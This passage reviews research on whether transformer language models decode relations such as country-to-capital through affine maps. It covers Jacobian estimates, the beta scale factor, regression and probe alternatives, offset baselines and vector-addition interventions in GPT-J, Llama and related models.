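Hernandez and colleagues used eight examples because that was the most they could fit on one of their graphics cards with GPT-J. For most relations, the scores level off after about five.

For each relation, they choose the layer for s with the highest causality score. For GPT-J, the chosen layers range from the token embeddings to layer 11, with a median of 6. For capitals it is layer 3, so a single matrix approximates about 25 layers of computation. Choosing by causality probably favors early layers, because edits to s stop working at earlier layers than predictions from s do. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) instead chose the layer by faithfulness, using the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. Of the six layers they tried, layer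 17, about halfway through the network, was the best for 15 of 28 relations. The selection rule may not fully explain this later layer, because the models also differ.

### What the average assumes

Hernandez and colleagues justify the average by writing F as an affine map plus an error that depends on the subject:

F(s) = Ws + b + ε(s)

Differentiating gives Jᵢ = W + ε′(sᵢ), so the average Jacobian is W plus the average of ε′. Under the paper's assumption that ε and ε′ are both zero on average over the relation's subjects, the average Jacobian is an unbiased estimate of W, meaning that it would equal W on average over many random choices of the eight subjects.

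We can assume without loss of generality that ε averages zero, since b can absorb any other average. The assumption about ε′ is restrictive because it requires the slopes at the subjects to average out to the slope from one subject to another, and a function can easily violate this.

Suppose that s and o are single numbers and F(x) = tanh(2x). This is an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply around 0 and flattens out as it approaches −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Let a relation have two subjects, at x = 1 and x = −1. Their outputs are 0.96 and −0.96, so a line through the origin with slope 0.96 fits both exactly. But each subject sits on a flat part of the curve, where the slope is

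2(1 − tanh²(2)) = 0.14

The two local slopes average to 0.14, and the two local constants, 0.82 and −0.82, average to 0, so the estimated map is 0.14x. It predicts outputs of 0.14 and −0.14, which are too small in magnitude by a factor of 6.8. Relative to the line that fits, ε is zero and ε′ is −0.82 at both subjects.

For the constant to be right, the errors in the slopes must also be uncorrelated with the states, which does not follow from the other two conditions. The formula for b subtracts each subject's own Jᵢsᵢ, so even when ε and ε′ each average zero, the averaged constant is off by the average of ε′(sᵢ)sᵢ. For example, if F(x) = x² with the same two subjects, both outputs are 1, so the right map has W = 0 and b = 1. The local slopes are 2 and −2, which correctly average to 0. But both local constants are 1 − 2 = −1, so the estimated map predicts −1 for both subjects instead of 1.

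### The scale factor beta

In GPT-J the averaged Jacobian errs in the same direction as in the tanh example. To measure the error, Hernandez and colleagues took pairs of subjects and compared the actual distance between their output states with the change that W predicts in that direction. The actual change was larger in all four relations for which they report it:

| Relation | Actual change divided by predicted change |
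|---|---|
| Athlete, sport | 2.5 |
| Country, capital city | 4.2 |
| Object, superclass | 3.1 |
| Name, birthplace | 4.3 |

The change in F between two subjects is the integral of its Jacobian along the line that joins them. A ratio above 1 therefore means that F is steeper, in the relevant direction, somewhere along that line than it is on average at the subjects used for the estimate. So F seems to behave like the tanh curve, flatter at actual subjects and steeper between them.

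Hernandez and colleagues attribute the problem to layer normalization, which rescales a hidden state before a sublayer uses it. Normalization largely removes changes in the length of s, and it removes changes in the length of o before the unembedding. They conclude that the Jacobian may give the right direction for a change but the wrong size. Xia and Kalita report that their results support this explanation.

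Normalization can cause an underestimate. If a map only rescales every vector to length 1, and two states of equal length are separated by an angle θ, the Jacobian at either state predicts only cos²(θ/2) of the actual change between the outputs. At 90 degrees, this is an underestimate by a factor of 2. A factor of 4.2 would require an angle of more than 120 degrees, and the states of two countries are unlikely to point in such different directions. One normalization step therefore probably can't explain the figure for capitals. But later layers normalize again, and other parts of the network, such as the softmax in attention, also have flat regions, so several such effects may combine.

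The scale factor β, set above 1, makes up for the underestimate:

F(s, c) ≈ βWs + b

Hernandez and colleagues set β once for each language model, at 2.25 for GPT-J. They tried values from 0 to 5 and chose the one for which faithfulness and causality agreed best across relations. (The edits behind the causality score always use β = 1.) All four measured ratios are higher than 2.25, and for capitals the corrected map still underestimates the change by a factor of almost 2. The underestimate seems to do little harm to the map's top predictions. Average faithfulness rises from 43% at β = 1 to 59% at β = 2.25, and is still 52% at β = 5.

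A correction that gets distances wrong can still work because the overall scale of the output hardly affects how tokens are ranked. βWs + b therefore gives almost the same ranking as Ws + b/β, so raising β amounts to shrinking the constant b. Without b, β would not affect the top token.

The best β also depends on the relations. Xia and Kalita found that β = 7 worked best for GPT-J on the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs that includes many grammatical relations, such as singular and plural. At that value, the constant has only a seventh of its original weight relative to Ws. This is consistent with their finding that Ws alone predicts GPT-J's answers nearly as well as the full map for relations between word forms. Merullo and colleagues chose a separate β for each relation because a single value could put some relations at a disadvantage.

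### The anchor and two conventions for beta

Substituting the formula for b into Ws + b gives another way to write the same map:

mean of F(sᵢ) + mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The first term is the average output state of the eight reference subjects, which Rohweder and colleagues call the anchor. For capitals, it is the average of eight states that each produce a capital, and it is the same for every country asked about. The second term depends on how the new country differs from the eight. For the map to produce "Paris", this term has to raise the score of "Paris" above those of the tokens that would score highest from the anchor alone.

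Rohweder and colleagues explain the need for β in these terms. Without scaling, the anchor dominates, and the map returns much the same object for every subject. Their version of the scaled map is

mean of F(sᵢ) + β · mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

This differs from the map that Hernandez and colleagues use. Here β multiplies the whole subject-dependent term, including the part −Jᵢsᵢ that belongs to the constant. Written in the form βWs plus a constant, the two conventions are:

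- Hernandez and colleagues hold the constant fixed at the mean of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ].
- Rohweder and colleagues recompute it for each β, as the mean of [F(sᵢ) − βJᵢsᵢ].

The outputs of the two versions differ by (β − 1) times the mean of Jᵢsᵢ, which is the same vector for every subject, so they agree when β = 1.

In the tanh example with references at 1 and −1, the mean of Jᵢsᵢ is zero, so the conventions agree at every β. With a single reference at 1, where the local slope is 0.14 and the output is 0.96, they agree only at β = 1. Keeping the constant fixed gives the map 0.14βx + 0.82, while recomputing it for each β gives 0.96 + 0.14β(x − 1). The true outputs are −0.96 at x = −1 and 0.96 at x = 1.

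| β | Fixed, at x = −1 | Recomputed, at x = −1 | Fixed, at x = 1 | Recomputed, at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.12 | −0.45 | 1.53 | 0.96 |
| 6.82 | −0.14 | −0.96 | 1.79 | 0.96 |

If a positive output means one answer and a negative output means another, the two conventions give opposite answers for the subject at −1 when β = 5, and the recomputed convention gives the correct one. The output for that subject has the correct sign only when β is above 5.8 with the fixed convention, or above 3.4 with the recomputed one.

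Changing β tilts the line around a point that depends on how the constant is set. If the constant is fixed, the line turns around x = 0, where there may be no subject. If it is recomputed from one reference, the line turns around that reference, so the map stays exact there for any β. If it is recomputed from several references, the map keeps the average output unchanged and magnifies departures from it.

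How much this matters for a language model depends on the mean of Jᵢsᵢ. If stretching s did not change F's output, Jᵢsᵢ would be zero and the two conventions would coincide. Rohweder and colleagues looked at this vector in a related setting, using eight French people as references and the prompt "{} is known for". When they applied the unembedding to it, the top tokens included "La", "Une" and "fils". So the choice of convention can raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, in this case French words, for every subject at once.

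A value of β from one convention should therefore not be used in the other. The published descriptions make this easy to miss. Rohweder and colleagues choose the layer and β for each relation and write that Hernandez and colleagues did the same, but Hernandez and colleagues fixed β once per language model. Rohweder and colleagues also use the word "anchor" both for the average output and, in their recombination experiments, for the whole constant, including the −βJᵢsᵢ part. In those experiments, even at β = 3, the term βWs was only about 0.8 times as long as that constant for two relations about countries and 0.4 to 0.6 times as long for two about athletes.

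### Fitting the map to data instead

The obvious alternative to the Jacobian is linear regression, which fits W and b to pairs of subject and output states by minimizing the squared error. On the two tanh subjects, regression gives the slope of 0.96 directly, without a β, because it uses the change from one subject to the other rather than the local slope at each subject.

With only eight subjects, however, a regression needs an extra rule to choose among the many matrices that fit. A common rule is to choose the smallest. This assumes that W has no effect in directions along which the eight subjects don't differ, so whatever is peculiar to a ninth country has no influence on its prediction. Hernandez and colleagues included a regression on eight examples among their baselines, and the Jacobian estimate predicted the model's answers better. The comparison shows that derivatives are a very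 efficient use of eight examples, but not that regression would still do worse with several hundred.

A second alternative trains the map to predict the correct token instead of matching the output state. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) keep the language model frozen, apply a trainable affine map to s, and pass the result through the model's output head. They train the map to raise the probability of the true object's first token, so the map's output need not resemble o as long as that token scores highest. Because the training target is the true object rather than the model's own answer, the map is trained to give a different answer where the model is wrong. It could therefore recover a fact that s contains but that the later layers fail to use.

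Any trained map may also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model does, an objection that Hernandez and colleagues raise against trained classifiers in general. Christ and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their main method trains a decoder with one compact set of shared parameters that generates the matrices for all relations, instead of training a free matrix for each. When they replaced the subject and object vectors with random ones, small versions of this decoder could not even memorize the training pairs, so a small decoder's success does depend on structure in the model's vectors. A free matrix with 16.8 million entries would fail this test because it can easily fit random vectors.

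Christ and colleagues report a mean faithfulness of 0.41, measured against the true objects, for Jacobian maps estimated from eight examples. Their compressed decoders do much better with under a million parameters, but those decoders were trained on the dataset itself. The result therefore shows how compactly the 47 relations can be stored, and does not compare the estimators on new subjects.

One can also train a map to reproduce the model's whole distribution over next tokens by minimizing the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This map is trained on the model's behavior instead of on true objects, but it is still fitted rather than computed from the model's derivatives.

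| Estimator | What it learns from | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged Jacobian | derivatives of F at a few subjects | slopes at the subjects match the slope between them, up to β |
| Regression from s to o | pairs of states | enough subjects, or a rule for the directions they leave open |
| Decoder trained on objects | subject states and true answers | that success in training reflects what s contains |

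The Jacobian is computed directly from the network that produces the answer, and its entries are derivatives rather than parameters trained to get answers right. This helps in the earlier example, where the state records the capital in two places but the later layers use only one. Because the two copies always agree, a regression cannot distinguish them, and the smallest matrix that fits will rely partly on the unused copy. A decoder trained on objects has the same problem. The Jacobian avoids it because changing the unused copy does not affect the output, so the derivatives with respect to that copy are zero.

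This advantage is limited because the layer and β are still tuned to the results. Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned both on the same subjects that they scored. Two numbers per relation can't encode a list of capitals, but tuning them this way can inflate the scores. There are also ways to extract a map from the network without derivatives. *TensorLens* (2026) rewrites the model's forward pass on each example as a linear transformation between the tokens of the sentence, and averages the result over examples of a relation. On held-out pairs, it reports a closer match to the model than earlier linear methods achieved. However, its map acts on the whole input instead of on s alone, so the paper addresses a somewhat different question.

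A more serious limit is that the Jacobian estimate can fail even when a good affine map exists. If the tanh curve is made ten times steeper, so that F(x) = tanh(20x), the outputs for the two subjects are almost exactly 1 and −1, and the line o = x fits them almost perfectly. But the slope at each subject is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so β would have to be about 3 × 10¹⁵, and in practice rounding errors would make the estimate useless. A regression would easily find the line. A low score for the averaged Jacobian is therefore weak evidence that a relation needs a nonlinear decoder, unless estimators that compare subjects directly, such as regression, also fail.

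## Tests of prediction on new subjects

Researchers compared offsets with linear maps on word vectors before they tried either on transformers. Comparing them on word vectors doesn't require choosing a layer or prompt.

### Offsets and matrices for word vectors

In *Relation Induction in Word Embeddings Revisited*, Bouraoui, Jameel and Schockaert (2018) built one model on each assumption. Both models learn from word pairs that share a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and then predict whether a new pair has the same relation. They report that standard methods based on translations perform poorly at this task.

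The first model keeps the offset but lets it vary from pair to pair. Coordinates where the offset is nearly the same for all training pairs count much more than those where it varies widely. The model also checks that both words are of the right kind, so it doesn't predict a capital for something that isn't a country. The second model drops the offset and assumes only that a linear map connects the two sets of words.

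An earlier version of the paper, *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings* (2017), explains why the two models might suit different relations. A country and its capital occur in similar contexts, so the countries and the capitals should be arranged in roughly the same way, and a translation can map one arrangement onto the other. Wines, however, vary in sweetness, acidity and tannin, while the foods that go with them vary in other respects, such as how healthy they are. The word vectors might contain enough information to pair wines with foods, but this would take a linear map rather than a single offset, because a linear map can send the direction for acidity to whichever direction among foods goes with it.

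A linear map needs more data, so Bouraoui and colleagues first compressed the source vectors. For n training pairs they kept (n − 1)/2 coordinates, or 22 for 45 pairs. They tested both models on three collections of 14, 40 and 36 relations, and included several kinds of wrong pairs, such as correct pairs in reverse order and countries matched with other countries' capitals. Both models were more accurate than existing approaches. A single rigid offset was therefore too simple, but one of the two models still relies on offsets, so the result doesn't show that relations need a matrix.

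Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, tried to derive which relations need which operation. They started from the theory that a word's vector compresses a record of how much more often the word occurs near each other word than chance would predict. "Milk" and "cheese" are related because both occur near words such as "breakfast", so their vectors should agree in some subspace but may differ elsewhere. Detecting this agreement takes a matrix that projects both vectors onto the subspace, because adding a vector cannot remove the differences. "King" differs from "man" by the contexts that go with "royal", and an offset captures that difference. Allen and colleagues argued that most relations combine the two patterns and so need both a matrix and an offset.

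They tested this on knowledge-graph models, including MuRE, which multiplies each coordinate of the subject by a number specific to the relation and then adds a vector. They also trained a version of MuRE that only adds the vector. A third model, DistMult, only multiplies. The scores below are the share of test questions about WordNet, a database of English words, for which the right answer ranked in the top ten.

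| Relation | Offset only | Multiplication only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivationally related form (lodge, accommodation) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Topic (quark, physics) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Part (aircraft, cabin) | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| More general term (land reform, reform) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| All ten relations | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Consistent with the theory, using both operations helps most on relations that change the context and hardly at all on closely related words, for which the offset-only models also learned shorter offsets. But adding multiplication to the better offset-only model gains only 5 points overall, less than the 14 points separating that model from TransE, another offset-only model, which scored 0.38. On a second set of facts, NELL-995, multiplication alone scored 0.51 and both operations together scored 0.52.

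Graph models also learn their entity vectors together with the relations, as Paccanaro and Hinton's method did. If such a model can represent a relation only as an offset, training can move the entity vectors until offsets work reasonably well. The states of a finished language model are already fixed, so plain translations should do worse on them.

### Five approximations of GPT-J

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues compared five maps on GPT-J. They used eight example subjects to estimate each map that needed examples, then measured faithfulness on other subjects of the same relation.

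| Approximation of o | What it tests |
|---|---|
| βWs + b, from the Jacobian | the full affine map |
| the same kind of map applied to the subject's embedding, before the first layer | whether the word's identity is enough |
| regression from s to o on eight examples | whether derivatives help |
| s + b, with b the average of o − s | translation |
| s itself | whether the answer is already at the top |

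The Jacobian map applied to s was the most faithful in all four categories of relation. Its faithfulness was low when it was applied to the subject's embedding instead, so the map depends on what the early layers add to the subject's representation. The translation and the identity also had low faithfulness.

Faithfulness averages 59% at β = 2.25 but varies widely across relations, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Hernandez and colleagues list scores for 46 relations; 31 of these scores are above 50%, and 22 are above 60%.

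| Relation | Distinct objects in the dataset | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective, comparative | 57 | 98% |
| Occupation, gender | 2 | 98% |
| Country, capital city | 24 | 88% |
| Occupation, age | 2 | 68% |
| Person, university | 69 | 64% |
| Word, first letter | 25 | 58% |
| Landmark, country | 91 | 36% |
| Person, mother | 962 | 14% |
| Company, CEO | 287 | 6% |

A score of 60% is harder to reach for some relations than for others. The map for the typical age of people in an occupation passes that mark with 68%, but there are only two possible answers. The map for universities passes with 64%, but the 69 universities start with only 37 different tokens, since many names begin with "University of". The map for first letters falls just short with 58%, which is arguably more impressive than either of those results. Relations whose objects are the names of people or companies tend to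 score worst, even though scoring only the first token makes them easier.

The scores depend surprisingly little on the wording of the prompt. Across four ways of asking for a capital, average faithfulness stayed between 84% and 87%, and across three ways of asking for an occupation it stayed between 41% and 46%. The order of the relations also carries over to other models. The rank correlation between GPT-J's scores and those of GPT-2 XL was 0.85, and it was 0.71 with LLaMA-13B. The two other models agreed less with each other, at 0.58. So how well an affine map works seems to depend partly on the relation and not just on the network. (Rohweder and colleagues have since applied the method to 28 relations in OLMo 3, a much newer model.)

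### Was the translation baseline fair?

The low score for translation would be strong evidence for a relation-specific matrix if translation had been given a good chance. It probably wasn't.

Let s̄ and ō be the averages of the subject and output states over the eight examples. The fitted offset is ō − s̄, so the translation predicts

s + b = ō + (s − s̄)

Like the Jacobian map, the translation adds a correction to the average output, but its correction is the difference between subject states. It therefore assumes that whatever distinguishes France from other countries at the position of "France" in layer 3 appears with the same direction and size at the position of "is" in the final layer.

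Both parts of that assumption are questionable. The directions may differ between layers, as the shared-matrix model allows, and the translation then fails even if the relation itself contributes only a constant. The sizes may also differ. Suppose the vector between two countries has length 1 in the middle layer and length 10 at the output. Even if the directions match perfectly, the translation supplies only a tenth of the required change. The average output may well outweigh that change, in which case the map would give nearly every country the same capital.

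The affine map had help with exactly this problem from its scale factor β. One could give the translation a scale factor too:

ō + β(s − s̄)

That would add one number to the model and show how much of the failure was due to size rather than direction. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layers to suit the affine map, and describe no separate search for the layer that best suits translation.

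Different directions are harder to correct for, and the shared-matrix model would be useful here. Hernandez and colleagues mention earlier methods that train one affine map per layer to approximate the model's next-token prediction directly, whatever the text is about. One could apply such a map to s and then add an offset for each relation. This might not work, because those maps are trained to predict the token that follows the subject and may discard facts about the subject that aren't needed for that. But it would be a fairer baseline than adding an offset with no change of coordinates.

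The baseline result is therefore evidence against the literal claim that o ≈ s + b for these relations in GPT-J. It doesn't show whether each relation needs its own matrix.

Hernandez and colleagues also conclude from the two simplest baselines that both the matrix and the constant are necessary. The translation leaves out the matrix, and the identity leaves out both. Neither baseline leaves out only the constant, so neither tests whether the constant is necessary.

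### Keeping the matrix and dropping the constant

Xia and Kalita ran the missing test by estimating W and b from eight examples, as before, and comparing βWs + b with Ws alone. They tested GPT-J on 38 of the 40 relations in the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 50 word pairs per relation. For Llama-7b, they also translated two of the relations into other languages.

| Relations | Matrix and constant | Matrix alone |
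|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations, GPT-J | 95% | 90% |
| Other relations, GPT-J | 61% | 40% |
| Singular to plural in four languages, Llama-7b | 68% | 56% |
| Thing to color, Llama-7b | 70% | 19% |

For relations between word forms, such as "society" and "societies", the constant adds little in English and somewhat more in the other four languages (German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese). For colors, the constant accounts for most of the improvement, and adding b to s without any matrix gets 45%.

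Xia and Kalita also tried a translation, and it did better than in the study by Hernandez and colleagues. It could not reproduce morphology, but it did well on many relations about meanings and facts, particularly those where dropping the constant made the affine map less accurate. The two studies used different relations and procedures. Xia and Kalita tried layers 3 to 9 and averaged the best result from each run, which may have favored the translation. The low score that Hernandez and colleagues found for translation therefore does not apply to GPT-J in general.

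A short companion paper, *Linear Decoding of Morphology Relations in Language Models* (2025), calls the matrix both necessary and sufficient for morphology. The failure of the two offset methods supports the claim that it is necessary, subject to the reservations about unchanged coordinates that apply to any such baseline. The claim that it is sufficient is more complicated, for three reasons.

Dropping b doesn't remove everything constant from the map. If s̄ is the average subject state, then

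Ws = Ws̄ + W(s − s̄)

and the first term is the same for every subject. It can raise the scores of plurals as a group just as b could. The 90% therefore shows that morphology doesn't need a separate constant, which is a weaker claim than that it needs no additive part.

Scoring by the first token also makes some of these relations easy. Xia and Kalita counted what the matrix alone ranked first at a fixed layer:

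| Relation | Full form | Stem only | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular to plural | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb to noun in -tion | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Adjective to noun in -ness | 7 | 35 | 6 |

The map did produce correct plurals, including irregular ones such as "children" and "women". But for nouns ending in -ness, it mostly returned the adjective it started from. If the tokenizer splits "righteousness" after "righteous", the first token of the model's own output is also "righteous", so a map that merely repeats the subject would count as faithful.

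The two groups may differ in whether answers resemble their subjects or are shared by many subjects, rather than in morphology. The plurals of the test words begin with 47 different tokens, while the nationalities in the relation between names and nationalities begin with only 13. When a few answers cover most subjects, a constant that favors those answers gets many right, and dropping it lowers accuracy substantially. Relations that add a prefix fit this explanation because they are morphological, but the words formed with "over-" begin with only four different tokens. Xia and Kalita list prefixes among the exceptions to their general pattern.

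The word-vector theory supports this, since Allen and colleagues also found that derivationally related words need hardly any offset. In their graph models, however, training places such words close together, so a near-zero offset gives the right answer. In GPT-J, an offset fails on morphology, so W must do more than copy the subject state.

### Predicting probabilities instead of top answers

Faithfulness depends only on the top token. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test of whether an affine map can reproduce the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed set of answers. The test is based on Marconato and colleagues' definition of relational linearity.

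Their subjects are whole sentences and their relations are questions about them. For example, the model reads "I will be going to the concert" with an instruction to identify the tense, and assigns probabilities to "past", "present" and "future". In a separate run it reads the sentence without the question, and Valer and colleagues take the hidden state at the last position. They then train a probe, which gives each answer y the score

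w_y · s + b_y

and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax (which exponentiates them and divides by their sum). Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's probabilities p to the probe's probabilities q, averaged over sentences:

KL = sum over answers of p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the model is certain of one answer, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives that answer. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.02 then corresponds to a probability of 98%, and 0.23 to 79%.

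Valer and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four datasets of about 8,000 to 10,000 sentences each. The tasks were to identify a sentence's language (out of 20), its tense (out of three), whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. They trained a probe on 80% of the sentences and tested it on the rest. Each training set has more than 6,400 sentences, which is in general too many for an affine function of Llama's 4,096-dimensional states to fit arbitrary values. As a further control, they trained the same probe on states shuffled among the sentences, and it did much worse in most cases.

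### Checking for constant answers

To detect answers so constant that a map with zero weights would reproduce them, Valer and colleagues compute a collapse score:

1 − H(average distribution) + average of H(each distribution)

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, scaled to run from 0 when one answer has all the probability to 1 when the distribution is uniform. If the model always gives all the probability to "past", both entropies are 0 and the score is 1. If its distribution is always uniform, both are 1 and the score is again 1. If it always gives all the probability to a single tense, but to each tense equally often, the average distribution has entropy 1 and the individual ones have entropy 0, so the score is 0.

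Gemma scored 0.91 on the question of fact or opinion, which makes that result nearly meaningless. The probe also matched its answers poorly, with an F1 score of 0.50. (F1 combines how many of the predictions for an answer are right with how many of its cases the probe finds, and 1 is perfect.)

Besides flagging bad cases, the collapse score gives a baseline for each of the other results. The best possible constant prediction is the model's average distribution, and its KL divergence from the model's answers is (1 − collapse score) × ln k, where k is the number of possible answers. The baseline is approximate because the full datasets differ slightly from the test sentences. The probe's figures are for a middle layer.

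| Model and question | Collapse score | KL, best constant | KL, probe | F1 against the model's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, language | 0.46 | 1.62 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Llama, tense | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Llama, fact or opinion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Llama, truth | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Gemma, language | 0.22 | 2.34 | 2.19 | 0.62 |
| Gemma, tense | 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
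| Gemma, truth | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

On tense, the probe matches both models' top answers equally well, but its divergence is over ten times larger for Gemma (0.23) than for Llama (0.02). This is partly because Gemma's answers vary more from sentence to sentence, so there is more to predict. The gap is much smaller when the probe is compared with the best constant prediction, relative to which it reduces divergence by 96% for Llama and 78% for Gemma.

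The results for truth in Gemma look far worse by this standard. The F1 score is 0.90, but the probe removes only about a fifth of the divergence that a constant prediction would leave, probably because the probe is overconfident. If the model always puts all its probability on one of two answers and the probe puts 98% on its own choice, being wrong one time in ten adds 0.1 × −ln(0.02) = 0.39 to the average divergence, which is nearly all of the probe's 0.42. A probe with the same top answers but less extreme probabilities could do better, so the large divergence is weak evidence that Gemma represents truth nonlinearly.

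Valer and colleagues also observed the reverse, that a classifier can match the model's top answers without matching its probabilities. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier, on Llama's states using only the model's top answers. It came close to the probe in F1 on all four questions, but its divergence on tense was 0.76, compared with 0.02 for the probe.

### The probe against the Jacobian

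Valer and colleagues also estimated Jacobian maps for the same questions, and found that these missed much of what the probe detected. For tense in Gemma, the Jacobian map's F1 score against the model's top answer was 0.48, compared with 0.95 for the probe. The two were close only on truth, where the Jacobian map did slightly better for Gemma, at 0.92 against 0.90. In two other cases the Jacobian map seemed to agree fairly well with the model, but this was not very informative because the model kept giving the same few answers. On the language question, for example, Gemma tended to answer "Arabic" or "Swahili".

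The comparison is weakened because the Jacobian method needed a different prompt, so the two methods were approximating different behavior. The Jacobian map was also computed from five sentences, while the probe was trained on thousands. In four of the eight combinations of model and question, the best β was 5, the largest value that Valer and colleagues tried. Xia and Kalita had found that 7 worked best for their relations in GPT-J, so a wider search might have helped.

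The results still fit the previous section's concern that derivatives can miss an existing affine map, but the probe may also have learned the task from its many examples. Llama identifies the language almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.97, so any classifier that recognizes Dutch from the hidden state will agree with Llama, whether or not Llama's answer depends on the state in the same way.

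The question of fact or opinion distinguishes these possibilities better, because Llama answers it poorly. Llama's F1 score against the correct labels is 0.63, just below the score from always choosing the more common label. The probe scores 0.88 against Llama's answers but only 0.63 against the correct ones, so it has learned to predict Llama's mistakes. This is good evidence that the state determines much of the model's answer in an affine way. It doesn't show conclusively how the model computes the answer, because the probe reads a state from a run whose input did not include the question.

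### Layers and paraphrases

In Llama, the probe could predict answers about language and tense from early layers, while its scores for truth and for fact or opinion rose until the middle layers. This order is plausible because recognizing Dutch takes less processing than checking whether a statement is true. In the last layers the divergence often rose again, although the top answers changed little. This resembles the affine map's failure in late layers for athletes' sports in GPT-J, but is much milder, perhaps because a few broad categories are preserved better than a particular fact.

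To test paraphrases, Valer and colleagues asked about the language of a sentence in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese. At Llama's middle layer, the F1 scores ranged from 0.90 for Italian to 0.98 for English. Gemma's ranged from 0.51 to 0.65. For truth, they replaced the answers "True" and "False" with "Valid" and "Invalid" or with "Yes" and "No". The scores barely changed at the middle layer of either model but differed considerably in Gemma's early layers.

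Llama's results are consistent with the theorem by Marconato and colleagues about paraphrases. The differences in Gemma don't contradict it, because Gemma may treat the wordings as different questions, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

### Which rankings these tests support

Prediction accuracy on held-out subjects can rank two maps for the same relation, prompt and model if both are fitted to similar data. By that standard, the clearest results are that the Jacobian map predicts better than a regression on eight examples in GPT-J, and that dropping the constant term worsens prediction more for colors than for plurals.

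Ranking relations by faithfulness is riskier, because some are easier to guess than others. "Occupation, age" scores above "word, first letter", but random guessing would get about half of the "occupation, age" answers right. A score for the best constant answer would help here, as it does for the divergences above. A map with W set to zero averages 17% across GPT-J's relations, which gives some idea of that baseline overall but not for any single relation.

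None of these experiments on language models includes the shared-matrix model. The 47 relations would allow a test of it because several share subjects. Countries, for example, appear with their capitals, largest cities, languages and currencies. One could fit a single matrix A to three of those relations, with a separate constant for each, and then estimate only a constant for the fourth. If A and the new constant predicted the fourth relation as well as that relation's own W does, the separate matrix would be unnecessary. Without such a test, the evidence favors an affine map over a plain offset for many relations but does not show that each relation needs its own matrix.

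The experiments also didn't include a nonlinear map trained on the same states, so they don't show how much prediction would improve without the restriction to affine maps. The score of 59% leaves a lot of room for improvement.

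## Tests by intervention: adding a vector and inverting the map

Unlike prediction tests, an intervention changes a hidden state partway through a run to check whether the rest of the model responds as the formula implies. It can therefore distinguish information the model uses from information that is merely present in s.

Hernandez and colleagues found that GPT-J's internal state often still contained the true answer when the model went on to give a false one. They gave GPT-J prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the same sentence a third time. The model ranked the true answer first in only 2% of cases. When they applied the affine map to the state at the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first in 54%.

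Researchers have changed the relation while keeping the subject, by adding a vector that stands for "capital of", and changed the subject while keeping the relation, by editing the state for France so that the language model answers "Berlin". The causal evidence for translation comes from adding relation vectors, and that for the affine model comes from editing subjects, so neither set of results is direct evidence against the other account.

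### Adding the output of an MLP

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, first examined how a prediction develops through the layers. They gave GPT-2 Medium one worked example of a country and its capital, asked for the capital of Poland, and applied the unembedding to the state at the last position after each layer. The top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onward. The model seemed to copy the country to the last position and then convert it into its capital. Most of the models they examined, which ranged from 124 million to 176 billion parameters, showed this pattern when naming capital cities, capitalizing words and putting verbs into the past tense.

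In the Poland example, the MLP at layer 19 made the switch. Merullo and colleagues saved that MLP's output vector and used it in other prompts that gave no hint of the task. Each prompt repeated three random words and a country, as in "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". The researchers replaced the outputs of the last six MLPs, in layers 18 to 23, with the saved vector and checked whether "Beijing" rose in the model's predictions.

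Adding the vector moved the right answer from about 10th place to about 3rd for the average country. The right answer reached first place for 21.3% of countries, 53.5% of words to be capitalized and 7.8% of verbs. These rates are modest, but each vector came from a single prompt, and there is no obvious reason why a vector from a question about Poland should make Beijing more likely. The most common failure, for about 37% of countries, was that the vector had little effect. Sometimes the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

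Merullo and colleagues studied the pattern across layers in models of a range of sizes, but they carried out most of their vector interventions on GPT-2 Medium, so the evidence from interventions is narrower. In GPT-J, the same procedure worked well for capitalization but had only weak effects on capital cities and past tenses. Replacing a single MLP in GPT-2 Medium moved the right answer up the ranking, but not to the top.

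They also added the vector at the last position rather than to s. The state there already decoded as "China", and "Beijing" ranked about 10th out of some 50,000 tokens. The vector therefore had to raise capital cities above "China" and a few other words, while something else favored Beijing over the other capitals. The shared-matrix model implies this division. Attention also kept running in the last six layers and may have brought in more information about China. But replacing the MLPs removed much of the nonlinear processing from those layers, so the result is fairly good evidence that the last step can be close to an addition.

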